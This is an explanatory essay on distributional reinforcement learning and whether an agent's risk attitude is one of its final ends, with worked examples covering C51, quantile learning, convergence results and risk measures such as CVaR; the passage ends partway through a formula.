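# Distributional value learning and whether risk attitudes are part of what an agent ultimately wants

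## What is a risk attitude, and what would make it a final end?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a program, robot or animal, can learn to act well by trial and error. Most reinforcement learning agents learn the average reward they can expect. Some learn the whole probability distribution of the reward, an approach called *distributional reinforcement learning*, and some of these use the distribution to avoid or seek risk. A *risk attitude* is a disposition to prefer one option to another with the same average reward because its possible rewards are more or less spread out. People have risk attitudes, and engineers can build them into machines. It is less clear what kind of thing a risk attitude is. An investor who turns down a fair bet may want safety for its own sake, may have a cautious way of pursuing money, or may just have come to expect too little from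 bets.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of taking each action in each state. For a bird that feeds at two patches, the state might be its position and hunger, the actions are flights to one patch or the other, and the reward is a number that grows with the food it finds.

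What matters to the agent in this model is the *return*, the total reward it collects from a given point on. Usually the total is *discounted*, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the next step, as 9 one step later, and as 8.1 one step after that. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next reward, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. Because the world or the policy may be random, one state can lead to many different returns. The *return distribution* gives the probability of each.

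A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of return, by default the average return. Suppose the bird predicts 3 from a patch and finds 6. The *reward prediction error*, the reward received minus the reward predicted, is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bird moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 6, to 3.3. An agent can also learn before all its rewards arrive. *Temporal-difference learning* corrects each estimate using the reward that has just arrived and the estimate for the next state. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates this with a weather forecast. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

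### Wanting something for its own sake

An agent wants a *final end* for its own sake and an *instrumental end* as a means to something else. Philosophers often draw this distinction in terms of desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire adds two refinements. First, a desire can be both final and instrumental. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Second, some desires look instrumental but aren't. Someone who wants to be civil, and therefore wants not to shout at a drunk in the street, sees keeping quiet as an instance of civility rather than a cause of it. The entry calls the desire to keep quiet a realizer desire.

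Reinforcement learning has a distinction that resembles the one between final and instrumental ends. Haas describes reward as the intrinsic desirability of a state or action, and contrasts it with expected value, which a state can have just because it leads to reward. In her example, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high expected value because the coffee can't be made without it.

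### A sure 4 against a gamble

Economists and decision theorists mostly agree on how risk aversion shows up in an agent's choices. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, give the usual definition: an agent is risk-averse with respect to some good if she always prefers a sure amount of it to a lottery that yields the same amount on average. A risk-seeking agent has the reverse preference, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Similarly, if two gambles have the same average but one is more spread out (a *mean-preserving spread* of the other), the risk-averse agent prefers the one that is less spread out.

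An agent can be risk-averse with respect to one good and risk-neutral with respect to another. Suppose a bird needs 3 units of food to live through the night, and can have either 4 units for sure or an even chance of 2 or 6. Both options give 4 units on average, but the gamble kills the bird half the time. A bird that takes the sure 4 is risk-averse with respect to food, but it may still be risk-neutral about survival and simply be making its survival as probable as possible. In that case, its caution about food is an ordinary means to an end, and explaining it requires no new theory.

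The definition also doesn't require any dislike of risk. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He refuses to trade it for an even chance of no copies or three. A decision analyst concludes that he must be risk-averse. The gambler answers that he has trained himself out of risk aversion, and that a second and third copy are nearly worthless to him. The analyst has a point under the definition, at least about copies of that book, but the gambler's reason for refusing has nothing to do with gambling.

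Without the threat of starvation, the bird's choice is a useful test case. The agent can have **a sure 4 or an even chance of 2 or 6**, where the numbers are amounts of some good and nothing else depends on the result. A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at 4 and does not care which option it gets, but the following three agents do.

*The curved-utility agent* maximises expected utility. It assigns each outcome a utility, averages the utilities by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. Its utility function is u(x) = −1/x, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that going from 2 to 4 improves matters more than going from 4 to 6. The gamble's expected utility is

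½ × (−1/2) + ½ × (−1/6) = −1/4 − 1/12 = −1/3.

A sure 3 also has utility −1/3, so the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 3. It takes the sure 4, which has a higher utility of −1/4.

*The probability-weighting agent* values outcomes linearly, so that 6 is exactly as far above 4 as 4 is above 2. Its peculiarity lies in how it treats chances. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, but where a risk-neutral agent would multiply that improvement by its probability p, this agent multiplies it by p²:

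2 + (½)² × (6 − 2) = 2 + 1 = 3.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes the rule in *Risk and Tradeoffs* and calls the function that turns p into a weight the agent's *risk function*.

*The asymmetric learner* tries the gamble repeatedly and corrects its estimate after each result, as the bird did above, but it learns three times faster from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. It has no curved utility function and gives probabilities no special treatment. If the corrections are small, its estimate also settles around 3, for a reason explained later in the account of learning rules.

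All three agents take the sure 4. They would also take a sure 3.10 over the gamble, but would choose the gamble over a sure 2.90. An observer who saw only which sure amounts each agent would accept in place of this gamble could not tell them apart. The observer would need to see their choices on other gambles or examine how they work internally.

### Where a risk attitude might lie

If an engineer wanted a reinforcement learning agent to prefer the sure 4, she could change any of at least four parts of it.

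She could change the *reward function*, the rule that fixes how much reward each event brings. For example, she could give the agent rewards of −1/2, −1/4 and −1/6 instead of 2, 4 and 6. An agent that maximises average reward will then behave like the curved-utility agent. This works for a single choice, but it is harder when rewards add up over many steps, because the utility of the total reward generally differs from the sum of the utilities of each reward.

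She could leave the rewards alone and change the *objective*, the quantity that the agent's whole policy is supposed to make as large as possible. The classical objective is the average return. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as the study of what happens when some other function of the return takes its place. One common choice is the entropic objective, which *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) writes, in the notation used here, as

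(1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where E stands for the average over possible returns and β is a number that sets the risk attitude. For small β this comes close to the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises spread, a positive β favours it, and as β approaches 0 the objective turns back into the ordinary average. The running gamble has a variance of 4. At β = −0.1 the objective puts it at about 3.8, and at β = −0.61 at about 3, which makes a fourth way of reaching the same number.

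Her next option is the *choice rule*, the procedure that picks an action once the agent has its estimates. Suppose an agent has learned, correctly, that the gamble yields 2 or 6 with equal probability. If it ranks options by their worst outcome, it takes the sure 4. Switching to a rule that ranks options by their average makes the agent indifferent, even though it has learned nothing new about the world. A learned return distribution is most obviously useful for this kind of choice rule. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) mentions the possibility of using one to control how much risk an agent seeks.

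The same paper gives a reason not to assume that every agent that chooses the wide gamble has a taste for risk. Its method, ReMax, scores behaviour by the expected best result from several tries, to encourage the agent to explore actions it knows little about. In the running example, an agent that can draw the gamble twice and keep the better result gets 6 three times in four and 2 otherwise, which is 5 on average. It should pick the gamble over a sure 4 even if it has no liking for spread.

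Finally, the *learning rule* is the formula the agent uses to correct its estimates. This is the only unusual part of the asymmetric learner. Its rewards are 2, 4 and 6, and it chooses the option with the higher estimate, so any designer who read only the code for its rewards and choice rule would expect it to be risk-neutral.

The other two agents are harder to classify, because a formula for an agent's preferences doesn't show which part of the agent produces them. The curved-utility agent's curve could come from its reward function, or the agent could equally have plain rewards and an objective that averages −1/G. The weighting p² could be in the objective that shapes the whole policy, or in a choice rule that the agent applies only after it has learned a distribution.

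### Which of these parts hold the agent's ends?

The obvious candidate for what an agent ultimately wants is its reward function. In a machine, the designer writes the reward function to tell the agent what to achieve, and everything else is there to help it get reward. Value estimates predict reward, and the policy uses those predictions to choose actions. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the general claim that all talk of goals and purposes amounts to talk of maximising the expected sum of rewards. Timothy Schroeder's philosophical theory of desire supports a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to desire something *is* to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The entry adds that many find this hard to accept, because it implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling anything about them or being moved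 to bring one about.

On this view, a risk attitude could be one of an agent's ends only if it were part of the reward function, and even that might not be enough. An agent that receives −1/x instead of x resembles Hansson's gambler in that it values each additional unit less than the last, which reflects how it values the amounts rather than its attitude to risk.

Someone might include the objective, as well as the reward function, in what an agent ultimately wants because a reward function alone does not rank options that involve chance. Two agents with the same rewards of 2, 4 and 6 will disagree about whether a sure 3.5 is better than the gamble if one maximises the average and the other maximises the entropic objective with β = −0.61. If what an agent wants is supposed to determine which prospects it prefers, then the rewards alone do not fully specify what it wants.

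Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give this thought a precise form. They do not start from rewards. They take a goal to be a preference ordering over probability distributions of *histories*, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They then ask when maximising an average sum of rewards can reproduce that ordering, with a discount that may vary from one transition to the next. The answer is that it can do so exactly when the ordering obeys five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory:

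- *Completeness*: the ordering compares any two distributions, if only to rank them equal.
- *Transitivity*: there are no cycles.
- *Independence*: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that yields an apple or chocolate to an equally weighted coin that yields a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Their fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories shrink the difference in preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount.

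Independence is the axiom that matters most for risk, and Bowling and colleagues connect it with risk-averse objectives. The curved-utility agent obeys it, but the probability-weighting agent violates it in some choices, so no reward function can reproduce all of that agent's preferences through averaging. Anyone who thinks that a goal is an ordering over distributions, and that such an agent has a goal, has to look for part of the goal in the objective. The theorem gives this view some further support. The discount is part of how an agent adds up rewards, and the theorem derives it from the agent's preferences, just as it derives the rewards. If the way an agent combines rewards across time can belong to its goal, perhaps the way it combines them across possible outcomes can too.

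An obvious reply is that calling the whole ordering a "goal" makes risk attitudes part of goals by definition, when a preference between gambles might come from ends together with something that is not an end. The theorem establishes which orderings a reward function can express, but not which features of an ordering the agent cares about for their own sake.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent that plans with a learned model of the world is generally not trying to maximise its reward signal. Its desires are in its learned value function and learned model of reward, which are separate from the true reward function. The essay pictures learning as a simple-minded demon that edits these desires whenever they fail to match the reward. On this picture, an asymmetric learning rule would directly change what the agent desires. However, the essay counts anything that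 leads an agent to do one thing over another as a desire, whether instrumental or final, so it does not follow that the asymmetric learner has caution as a final end.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates two jobs that the standard model gives to reward. Reward supplies the signal that corrects value estimates, and it is also what the agent tries to maximise. He thinks that in natural agents these come apart. A biological reward signal is *evidence* about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about distance, and evidence can mislead. If basic value tracks healthy eating while the signal tracks sugar, learning will not arrive at the right values. A brain whose reward signal flattened out for large rewards might be in a similar position: the flattening would make the animal cautious, and yet it might be a distortion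 in the evidence and no part of what the animal is after. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that it is incomplete to identify an agent's values either with the expected value of actions or with the intrinsic reward of outcomes. So the reward function, with or without the objective, is a reasonable first guess about where ends are, and a contested one.

### Three answers

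Suppose an agent takes the sure 4, and nothing outside the choice, such as hunger, explains why. What kind of thing is its caution?

A risk attitude might be **an end**. Stefánsson and Bradley hold that risk attitudes are desires about how chances are distributed. An agent can care about a *chance proposition*, a statement about the objective probabilities of outcomes, as well as the outcomes themselves. For an agent that wants safety in this way, taking the sure 4 would be an instance of safety, as keeping quiet is an instance of civility.

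A risk attitude might be **a way of pursuing ends**. Two people can want money equally, agree on every probability, and still differ over whether to secure a moderate amount or take a chance on a large one. In Buchak's account, the risk function describes this difference. It measures "how an agent structures the realization of his aims", and is neither a belief nor a desire. The hungry bird's caution is different because the bird wants safety as a means, so its caution follows from its ends and the probabilities. The risk function is something an agent needs in addition to both.

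Or it might be **a feature of estimation**. The agent takes the sure 4 because the way it learns leads it to estimate the gamble at 3. That estimate is off by 1 as a prediction of the average, but it could be an accurate estimate of some other property of the gamble.

Removing an agent's caution and leaving everything else in place would have different effects depending on the kind of caution. If caution is an end, the agent no longer wants something it used to want. If it is a way of pursuing ends, the agent wants the same things but pursues them differently. If it comes from estimation, the only change may be a better forecast. The answer need not be the same for every agent, and a single animal could have more than one kind of caution.

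## How does an agent learn a whole distribution of returns, and does that make it sensitive to risk?

An ordinary value estimate can't distinguish the sure 4 from the gamble, because both average 4. An agent that learns return distributions can, because it learns that one option always returns 4 and the other returns 2 or 6 with equal probability. The standard distributional algorithms don't make the agent sensitive to this difference, because they pick the action whose distribution has the highest average. They were designed to improve scores and did, and researchers have spent most of a decade working out why.

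### From averages to distributions

The *Bellman equation* relates the value of an action to the value of whatever comes next. Write Q(s, a) for the average return from taking action a in state s and following a fixed policy from then on. Then

Q(s, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′, A′)],

where R is the next reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the policy picks there.

Both sides are averages. The left side averages the random return G(s, a), and the right side averages R + γG(S′, A′). Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, remove the averaging and work with the random quantities themselves:

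G(s, a) =ᴅ R + γ G(S′, A′).

This is the *distributional Bellman equation*. It follows from the definition of the return, which is always the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state. It doesn't follow from the ordinary equation alone, because two random quantities can have the same average but different distributions, as the sure 4 and the gamble do.

The right-hand side has three sources of randomness. The reward R can vary even when the state and action are the same. The next state S′ and action A′ can vary because the world and the policy may be random. The return from there on, G(S′, A′), is also random, and γ discounts it by one step. The symbol =ᴅ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, not that they are the same number. Two birds that try the gamble face the same distribution, even if one gets 2 and the other gets 6.

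The spread of G is also different from the agent's ignorance. A bird that has visited a patch only once may have little idea what the patch yields on average. More visits will fix that, but they won't turn the gamble into a sure 4.

The distributional equation is almost as old as the ordinary one. According to Bellemare and colleagues, earlier work in reinforcement learning used return distributions for specific purposes, such as designing risk-sensitive algorithms. They proposed learning the distribution whether or not risk was a concern.

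### One backup, step by step

A *backup* computes a new estimate for one state from the current estimates for the states that can follow it. Suppose the bird sets off and eats a berry worth 1 on the way to one of two equally likely patches. The first patch always yields 4, and the second yields 2 or 6 with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.9.

1. Mix the distributions of the possible next states, weighting each by the probability of landing there. This gives 2 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ½ and 6 with probability ¼.
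2. Shrink the returns by the discount. They become 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4, with the same probabilities.
3. Shift them by the reward. Adding 1 gives 2.8, 4.6 and 6.4.
4. Project the result back into the format in which the agent stores distributions.

The last step has no counterpart in ordinary learning, where a backup turns numbers into another number. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare explains why distributions need this step. If a state has four possible successors, each with m possible returns, the new distribution may have 4m possible returns, and the next backup may raise that to 16m. To limit this growth, the agent stores every distribution in a fixed format and replaces each new one with a close match in that format.

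Suppose the format is a grid of whole numbers. The usual projection splits each probability between the two nearest grid points, giving more to the closer one. The probability of ½ at 4.6 becomes 0.2 at 4 and 0.3 at 5. Treating 2.8 and 6.4 in the same way gives this distribution:

| Return | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

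The projected distribution has an average of 4.6, the same as the ordinary Bellman equation gives (1 + 0.9 × 4). *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that this projection always preserves the average if the grid covers the whole range of returns. It does not preserve the spread, and in this example the variance rises from 1.62 to 1.84. This doesn't affect an agent that uses only the average, but one that used the spread would slightly overestimate the risk.

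### Fixed returns or fixed probabilities

The two best-known methods are the *categorical* method, which fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each, and *quantile regression*, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns.

Bellemare and colleagues introduced the categorical method in an agent called C51, named for its 51 grid points, which they spaced evenly from −10 to 10. A smaller grid of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 shows how one update works. A bird that knows nothing about the gamble starts by giving each return a probability of 0.2. It tries the gamble and gets 6, with no further rewards to come, so the target distribution has all its probability on 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bird's new distribution is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the target. The probability of 6 rises to 0.28 and the others fall to 0.18.

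The average of the bird's distribution has moved from 4 to 4.2. An ordinary learner that started at 4 would also have reached 4.2, a tenth of the way to 6. After many tries, with a learning rate that shrinks over time, the bird's distribution has half its probability on 2 and half on 6.

In C51, a neural network outputs the 51 probabilities. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy* between its output and the projected target, rather than mixing distributions directly. Cross-entropy is the standard measure of error for programs that sort things into categories, and C51 in effect treats each possible return as a category.

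Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned this around. Their agent stores N returns, θ₁ to θ_N, and gives each a probability of 1/N. Each θᵢ is an estimate of a *quantile*, the value below which a given share of returns falls. The shares are τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2N, so two quantiles have shares of ¼ and ¾. After each result, the agent makes the correction

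θᵢ ← θᵢ + α(τᵢ − 1 if the result is below θᵢ, or τᵢ − 0 if it is not),

where α is the learning rate. When the agent still has returns ahead of it, the "result" is the reward plus the discounted value of a return drawn from its distribution for the next state.

Suppose the bird's two quantile estimates are 3 and 5, and its learning rate is 0.4, which is large enough to make the steps easy to see. It gets 6, which is above both estimates, so the lower one rises by 0.4 × ¼ to 3.1 and the upper one rises by 0.4 × ¾ to 5.3. Next it gets 2, which is below both, so the lower one falls by 0.4 × ¾ to 2.8 and the upper one falls by 0.4 × ¼ to 5.2, leaving them further apart than they started. With smaller and smaller steps, they settle at 2 and 6.

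Each update depends only on whether the result is above or below the estimate, so a result of 600 would have moved the estimates exactly as far as the 6 did. If the update also depended on the size of the error, as the asymmetric learner's does, each estimate would settle on an expectile instead of a quantile.

Both the quantile and categorical formats can produce something that looks like a risk attitude by accident. Suppose a gamble returns 40 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. An agent with four quantiles, at shares of ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞, puts all of them at 0, because nine results in ten are 0. It values the gamble at nothing and would take a sure 1 instead. If the 40 were a loss, all four quantiles would still be 0, and the agent would not accept a sure loss of 1 to avoid the gamble. A categorical agent whose grid stops at 10 records the 40 as a 10 and values the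 original gamble at 1, just like an agent whose utility stops rising at 10.

This behaviour comes entirely from estimation, not from either agent's goals or choice rule. It also goes away with a better format. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* that when rewards are bounded, the error in the average shrinks at least in proportion to the number of quantiles. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles.

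### Does the learning settle down?

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, an agent's estimates converge even though it learns from those same estimates. Their proof uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which in its simplest form is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Turning a sure 4 into the gamble means moving half the probability down by 2 and half up by 2, so the distance is 2. After a backup with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1, they become a sure 4.6 and an even chance of 2.8 or 6.4, which are 1.8 apart. The discount shrinks the distance by a tenth, and the reward doesn't change it because it shifts both distributions equally.

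Mixing can't widen the largest gap either. So if two agents start with different estimates, each round of backups multiplies the largest difference between their estimates for any state by at most γ. An operation that shrinks differences this way is called a *contraction*. It has exactly one fixed point, here the true return distributions, and repeating it converges to that point from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, at most about half a percent of the original error remains after fifty rounds.

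Whether the distributional backup is a contraction depends on the choice of distance. It is not a contraction in *total variation*, which measures how much probability two distributions put in different places. By that measure, the sure 4 and the gamble are as far apart as possible both before and after the backup.

The projection step changes which distance works. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) show in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a categorical backup followed by projection is not in general a contraction in the higher-order Wasserstein distances, which give large gaps more weight. It is a contraction in the *Cramér distance*, the square root of the total squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions, and each round multiplies that distance by at most √γ. Finer grids bring the fixed point closer to the true distributions.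 They also prove that learning from samples converges for an agent that keeps a separate entry for every state and mixes distributions as the bird did. For quantiles, Dabney and colleagues prove that backup and projection together are a contraction in the largest gap between matching quantiles.

Learning quantiles from samples is harder to analyse. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that it converges with probability 1, although it may have several fixed points. In the gamble, for example, an agent with a single quantile looks for the median, and every number between 2 and 6 has half the results below it, so any of them can be a fixed point. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a suitable schedule of learning rates, the error after T updates falls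 roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The proof assumes that rewards vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a gamble with just two payoffs.

So far, the agent's policy has been fixed. An agent that is improving its policy instead uses the *optimality operator*, a backup that assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated average return. Bellemare and colleagues show that the averages still converge to the best achievable values as quickly as in ordinary learning. The distributions may not converge, because this operator is not a contraction in any distance between distributions.

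Their counterexample also works with the bird. Suppose the gamble is slightly better than the sure 4, paying 2.01 or 6.01, and the bird's estimates are right except that it expects 1.99 or 5.99 from the gamble. Its largest error is 0.02. But 1.99 and 5.99 average 3.99, so the bird prefers the sure 4. Without discounting, the backup then sets the estimate for the state just before the choice to a sure 4, when the correct answer is an even chance of 2.01 or 6.01. The error in the distribution grows from 0.02 to 2, while the average for that state is off by only 0.01.

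The original choice, between a sure 4 and a gamble that returns 2 or 6, is an exact tie in average return. Bellemare and colleagues show that under some tie-breaking rules, the estimate for the earlier state can switch forever between the safe distribution and the risky one, while its average stays at 4. Both actions maximise the average return, so an agent with only that objective has no reason to prefer either distribution.

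Consistent tie-breaking gives the operator a single fixed point, but that doesn't always guarantee convergence. The categorical learner that Rowland and colleagues analysed in 2018 converges if only one policy is optimal and the grid covers every target, and choosing the action whose learned distribution has the highest average is then optimal. They point out that this depends on the projection preserving averages. Rounding each return to the nearest grid point would lose the guarantee.

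A designer who only needs averages can rely on distributional learning about as much as on ordinary learning. The learned shape of the distribution is less reliable while the policy is still changing, because a small error in an average can switch the agent's prediction from a safe future to a risky one.

### Seeing risk and ignoring it

C51 and the quantile agent built by Dabney and colleagues both compute the average of each action's distribution and take the action with the highest average, apart from an occasional random action to explore. Once they have learned about the gamble, they choose as a risk-neutral agent would. If the sure amount is lowered to 3.99, they take the gamble, even though they have accurately learned that it has an even chance of returning only 2.

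Such an agent represents risk but is indifferent to it, though its behaviour can look careful. Bellemare and colleagues show the distributions C51 learned at one moment in *Space Invaders*, when three actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The distributions for those actions place substantial probability on a return of 0, and C51 prefers the other actions. But a chance of getting nothing also lowers the average return, so an agent that ignored spread would avoid the same three actions.

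Learning a distribution is therefore not enough to give an agent a risk attitude. It isn't necessary either, since the curved-utility agent can learn only average utilities and still turn down the gamble. Anyone who finds a return distribution in a machine, or a reward distribution in neural activity, still has to check whether anything besides its average affects what the agent does.

### Why learn the distribution, then?

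In 2017 the practical case rested on Atari 2600 games, at the time a standard test for agents that learn from the screen. The baseline was DQN, a 2015 agent that learns average returns with a neural network. Bellemare and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues report the best scores on 57 games as percentages of a human player's:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
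| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 |
| Best earlier variant of DQN | 592% | 172% | 39 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 |
| Quantile agent | 915% | 211% | 41 |

The means need careful interpretation. Bellemare and colleagues first published a mean of 1010% for C51 and later corrected it, because they had let episodes of one game, *Atlantis*, run longer than the usual 30 minutes. Even after the correction, C51 scored 5,199% of the human level on *Atlantis*, and one score that high can substantially raise a mean over 57 games. The medians show a smaller gain over the best earlier variant, but that variant combined several other improvements to DQN that C51 did not use.

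Later agents surpassed these scores long ago, but the scores raised a lasting question about why learning a whole distribution of returns should help an agent that uses only its average.

In the simplest setting, learning a distribution doesn't change the agent's choices. Lyle and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a distributional one given the same experience. They prove that if each keeps a separate entry for every state, their averages start out equal, and the distributional learner uses a standard update such as the bird's, then the averages remain equal at every step. The bird's move from 4 to 4.2 is one example. The two learners therefore make the same choices, and the distributional one can't have an advantage from less noisy averages. In a 12-by-12 grid world with the same random seed, the two performed identically. But the paper also describes an update that adjusts individual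 probabilities instead of cumulative ones, and its averages drift away from the ordinary learner's.

Lyle and colleagues then moved to learners that estimate value as a weighted sum of fixed features. In theory, the right distributional update still matches the ordinary one. In tests on two small control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, the distributional learners did worse than the ordinary ones. C51 generally beat DQN only when the fixed features were replaced with a small neural network, so the benefit seemed to involve how the network learns.

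One explanation is that predicting distributions changes the features a network develops. A network that predicts averages has to separate two states only if their averages differ, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) points out, while one that predicts distributions also has to separate states with the same average but different distributions. An ordinary network therefore doesn't have to separate states that lead to the sure 4 from states that lead to the gamble. Features that distinguish those states may become useful if the world or the agent's policy changes. Bellemare and colleagues similarly suggested in 2017 that predicting the probability of every possible return gives the network many more things to learn from.

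Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stop Regressing* by keeping C51's grid and cross-entropy but dropping the return distribution. Their method, HL-Gauss, computes an ordinary target number and spreads it over the nearby grid points in a bell shape. For the state just before the gamble, with no reward in between and no discount, C51's target would have half its probability on 2 and half on 6. The HL-Gauss target would be a single hump around 4, just as it would be if the next state offered a sure 4.

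HL-Gauss beat C51 across 60 Atari games, and both beat the usual squared-error training. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that C51's gains may come more from its cross-entropy loss than from learning the return distribution. The gain disappeared when they had a network that output probabilities but trained it with squared error. HL-Gauss also held up better than squared error when they added random noise to the rewards. On games without random disturbances to the agent's actions, it did about as well as squared error and still better than C51. C51's scores are therefore weak evidence that learning return distributions helps a network, though these results don't rule out that it sometimes does.

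Quantile learning can also improve estimates of average returns, even without a neural network. Rowland, Tang and colleagues compared it with ordinary temporal-difference learning in nine small environments, using 128 quantiles and judging both methods only on those estimates. Quantile learning was usually more accurate where rewards or transitions were random, especially where rewards were occasionally very large. Ordinary temporal-difference learning was far more accurate in a fully deterministic environment.

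The update rule explains much of this. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rare reward of 600 raises an ordinary estimate of 4 by almost 60 but moves each quantile by less than 0.1. As a result, the quantile learner's estimates fluctuate less, but their average has a small permanent error. This is compatible with the proof by Lyle and colleagues, who did not study quantile updates and whose result depends on the two learners' averages changing by the same amount at each update.

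Learning the whole distribution also takes little extra data. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent that can draw sample transitions from every state needs essentially no more samples to estimate the return distributions accurately than to estimate the average returns.

None of these explanations implies that the agent has a preference about the spread of returns. Better features, a better-behaved error measure and resistance to rare, extreme rewards all help an agent whose only goal is a high average return.

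### The methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the approach without changing this. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted total. The usual distributional Bellman equation doesn't apply there, so the paper derives new algorithms, which perform competitively with their non-distributional counterparts.

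*φTD* (Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fix either the returns or the probabilities. It compares a prediction with its target through the *characteristic functions* of the two distributions, which describe each distribution as a combination of waves. The agent can then learn returns and probabilities together, or use mixtures of smooth curves, without a separate projection formula. The paper also points out that the convergence proofs for the categorical method rely on the Cramér distance, while the agents people train minimise cross-entropy, a gap that has been open since C51. The paper's agent still picks the action with the highest average return.

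*Value as Memory* (2026), a method for improving robot policies, trains a network to predict a probability for each of several evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The network first learns from demonstrations how far along a task is, then learns from whether the robot succeeds. To train the policy, the method reduces this distribution to its average and uses that number to judge the robot's actions. A state where success is certain, but far enough away that discounting halves its value, can therefore get the same score as one where the robot is about to succeed or fail with equal probability.

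## How is a learned distribution turned into risk-sensitive choice?

An agent that has learned that one option returns 4 and the other returns 2 or 6 still needs a way to rank them. It can use a *risk measure*, a rule that turns a return distribution into one number, and pick the option with the highest number. This is enough for a single choice. Over a series of choices, the agent can apply the measure either to the total return from the start or only to the return still to come, and the two methods can lead to different actions. The most common algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best actions under either method.

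### Four kinds of risk measure

*Mean minus variance* subtracts a penalty for spread from the average. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

E[G] − λ Var[G],

where a larger λ means more caution. An agent with λ = 0.25 values the running gamble at 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 3. The measure is easy to compute, but it can recommend absurd choices. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so the same agent values it at −1.25 and would turn it down as a gift. Variance also depends on the units in a way that Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, count against it. If the bird counts its food in half-units, the gamble becomes 4 or 12, and the agent values it at 4 half-units, which is only 2 of the original units.

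The *entropic* measure described earlier, (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], never ranks an option lower because it gains a chance of extra reward. It also lets an agent ignore what it has already earned when choosing. If the agent has collected r so far, then exp(β(r + G)) = exp(βr) × exp(βG), so r multiplies the average for every option by the same factor and can't change their order.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst given fraction of outcomes. If q(u) is the return at quantile u, and α is the fraction, then

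CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du.

For the running gamble, the worst half of outcomes all pay 2, so CVaR at ½ is 2. The worst two thirds adds a sixth in which the gamble pays 6, so CVaR at ⅔ is (½ × 2 + ⅙ × 6) ÷ ⅔ = 3. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, mention that banking regulation has adopted measures of this kind as a standard.

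*Distortion measures* generalise CVaR by giving each quantile a weight:

∫₀¹ q(u) φ(u) du,

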